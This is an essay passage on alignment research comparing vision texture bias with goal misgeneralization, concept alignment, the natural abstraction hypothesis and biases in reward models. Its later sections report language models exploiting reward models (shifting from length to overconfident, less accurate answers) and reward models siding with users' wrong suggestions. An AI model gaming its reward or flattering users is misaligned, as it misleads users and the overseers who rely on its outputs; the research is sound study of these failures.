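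The way screens encode colour seems to explain this. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either. An agent that uses the red channel can see a yellow gem but has trouble seeing a green line, while one that uses the green channel can see both. Which channel an agent came to use could depend only on the random seed for its training run. The apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore largely a by-product of which channel an agent happened to use, though some agents didn't fit this account.

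### Wrong labels and wrong goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and others give a broader definition that doesn't require reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it does well in training but behaves in a way that fits a different goal in a new setting, even though it is capable of the intended task. It counts as capable if a little tuning would be enough to make it do that task. "Goal" only describes the model's behaviour, so the model needn't have desires or an internal representation of the goal.

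One example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

Another example is the language model Gopher, which was given ten worked problems that each had two unknown values to ask the user about. Given "6 + 2", it responded with "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to ask at least one question, although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

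Some image classifiers meet this definition too. A network that consistently classifies by texture, and needs only slight retraining to classify by shape more often, has arguably kept its capability and misgeneralized its goal. The definition therefore doesn't sharply separate a wrong goal from a recognition error. The difference still matters in practice, because better vision will make a robot safer if it has the right goal but fails to recognise a hairless cat, while a robot whose goal is to protect fur will only get better at finding fur.

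*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that if a planning agent is biased in how it judges outcomes, improving its predictions makes it better at reaching the wrong outcome. Such an agent might use one model to predict what its actions will do and another to judge how good the results are. Langosco and colleagues likewise argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. Their evidence that agents learn wrong goals comes from simple games, and they are extrapolating from it to catastrophe.

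### Concepts before values

Much of the writing on alignment is about how to give AI systems human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems first need to share concepts. They give the example of a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. An adult and the child may both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about how, because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume.

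Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already turned a version of this idea into a mathematical model. An observer watches someone's route ζ and tries to infer what the person values, R. Standard methods assume that the person understands the surroundings correctly. The paper's observer also infers the person's own picture of how the surroundings work, T̃:

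$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Suppose Alice goes out for coffee three times. On one trip she can easily reach both a bakery and a fast-food restaurant, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that an observer starts with no opinion about her tastes or about whether she knows the building is unlocked.

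An observer who assumes that she knows about the building will put the probability that she prefers the bakery at only 5%, since she went there once in three trips, while one who allows that she may not know will put it at 91%. In the paper's simulations, the standard method also confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method got it right. The researchers also asked 100 people to judge such routes, and their answers were much closer to the joint method's.

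This study supports the premise that people's goals depend on their own concepts. However, its machine errs because it doesn't account for what a person believes, not because it mistakes fur for a cat, and the study didn't test vision networks.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), by Sucholutsky and others, concludes that two systems can give the same outputs with different representations, and different outputs with similar ones. A system therefore doesn't have to match human representations to behave as people want, and matching them doesn't guarantee that it will. Matching them may still help, because the representations a system already has constrain what it learns later.

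### When perception systems used the wrong cue

*Concept Alignment* also cites real failures. In the most serious, a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. Rane and colleagues attribute the death to the system's failure to understand that people sometimes cross the road outside crosswalks. They mention the crash only in passing and don't discuss other possible causes, so it isn't clear how much the missing concept contributed. They also mention a classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background.

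Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite a system that classified skin lesions as malignant when the photograph included a ruler, and the pneumonia detector described earlier identified the hospital a scan came from. A doctor who trusted either system could have made a harmful decision.

In all these cases the misleading cue was something around the object, such as a crosswalk, snow or a ruler. The cases show that relying on the wrong cue can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence about whether preferring texture over shape is dangerous. They are also recognition errors, made by systems that weren't pursuing goals of their own.

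### Reasons to think it matters little

The evidence for texture bias is strongest for older CNNs. Some newer networks come close to people on the anagram test or on shape bias, so future systems may rely less on texture. However, several vision-language models still missed large hidden shapes. Texture is sometimes the right cue, such as for recognising farmland from above.

A more basic objection is that many of the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as honesty and consent, have no shape. A network that has learned how an elephant's trunk attaches to its head hasn't thereby learned to distinguish an honest answer from a flattering one. Vision experiments can illustrate how a model might learn the wrong concept of honesty, but we can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

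### Would capable systems learn human concepts anyway?

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more general reason for optimism. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: that most physical systems have a short summary containing everything relevant to distant parts of the world, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries. For example, anyone who wants to predict what a gearbox will do needs to know the angle of each gear but not the motion of its atoms.

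If this is right, a capable system will probably have a concept of "cat" close to ours. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, suggest that concepts already largely converge in practice, but acknowledge that the field has lacked the mathematics to guarantee it. They prove that under certain conditions one agent can translate its concepts into another's, even if those conditions hold only approximately. Their proof helps only if the concepts people care about meet the conditions.

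In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined Wentworth's earlier work. They found the general idea plausible and worth pursuing, but pointed out that none of the theorems showed that different minds learn the same concepts. Several theorems concerned what remains relevant at an infinite distance, where even the speed of a gear no longer matters. The results also depended on how one describes a system. For example, the positions of two particles that are always on the same side of a line share information, but their midpoint and the distance between them may share none.

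One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thought that "trees" was much more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", which depends on human instincts and history. Wentworth replied that not every mind needs every natural concept. He claimed that these concepts are distinct enough for a few examples to show which one someone means.

The cats and elephants suggest a difficulty with that reply. Fur is a good candidate for a natural concept too, since you can predict what the rest of an animal's coat looks like from one patch. If every example of a cat has both fur and a cat's outline, the examples don't determine which concept people mean, even if the two are distinct. A network could therefore attach the word "cat" to the wrong concept even if the hypothesis is true.

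Comparisons between networks have also produced weaker evidence of convergence than researchers first thought. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores for the agreement that larger models would show by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity hardly rose with scale after this correction. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. These results only measure agreement between models, and two models could agree because both group animals by their fur.

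### Reward models that go by length and style

The closest counterpart to texture bias in language is in reward models. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, then train a reward model to predict the choice. If the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

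Developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for human judgement, but it can learn to rely on surface features that often accompany good answers.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They tested four reward models and three language models used as judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. Further training on pairs in which the altered answer was marked as worse reduced the rate of disagreement to 32.5%.

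Some tests resemble cue-conflict images. The "hard" part of a benchmark called RM-Bench pairs a better answer in a plainer style with a worse one in a more elaborate style, while in the "easy" part the better answer also has the more elaborate style (*BiasReducer*, 2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compared its correction method, patterning, with a simple correction for length.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
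|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
| Correction for length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

The length correction greatly improved accuracy on the hard pairs, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell below chance, so the model had apparently gone from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. Its average accuracy over the three parts also fell, from 66.5% to 61.7%. These figures come from a single run, but they show that judging a correction only by cases where the old cue is wrong can be misleading.

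In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs of similar overcorrection in widely used reward models. For school maths problems, they compared wrong answers with short and long versions of correct ones. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The same study provides evidence that a model can contain relevant knowledge without using it. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With this message, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Better concepts might not fix this, since the models could already identify the right answer. The researchers reduced the length bias by removing a single direction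 from a model's internal activity, but using this method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

### What happens under optimisation

Biases in a reward model matter more once a language model trains against it, because the language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers:

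$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here R<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 8, cutting an answer from 204 tokens to 170 gains about 2.7 points.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
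| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, though, didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, which reward models also tend to score highly. The rise in confidence is more direct evidence of this shift than the drop in accuracy, because shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons.

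They also prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. To tell the two apart, developers have to examine the answers a language model gives after training against the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

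### Where the analogy with vision fails

Lamparth and colleagues compare this shift to shortcut learning, where suppressing one cue leads a network to rely on another. The comparison holds for shortcuts in general but not for the contrast between local and global cues, because length and vagueness are both properties of the whole answer. A reward model that relies on length is using a global cue, though not the one people care about.

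The human labels used to train reward models also differ from those used to train image classifiers. People who label photographs of cats are usually right about which animals are cats, so a network that identifies cats by their fur has learned something other than what the labelers meant. But people who compare answers are themselves drawn to some surface features. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Of the reward models' preferences, the one for lists also came closest to human preferences, so a reward model that favors lists may have correctly learned what annotators prefer.

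If so, the problem is the reward, not how the model generalises. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how well the system scores. An agent with a badly specified reward can score highly while doing something nobody wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it had trained on. Adding levels with the coin in other places helped the CoinRun agent, but adding more comparisons from the same annotators would only reinforce their preference for lists.

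Optimisation makes the language case more worrying than the vision case in one respect. A classifier processes the photographs people give it, and few of those show hairless cats. But a language model in training generates its own answers and is rewarded for any that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so even a rare mistake can shape its behaviour. None of these studies tested whether making a vision network rely on shape would bring an agent's goals or a reward model's judgements closer to what people intend.
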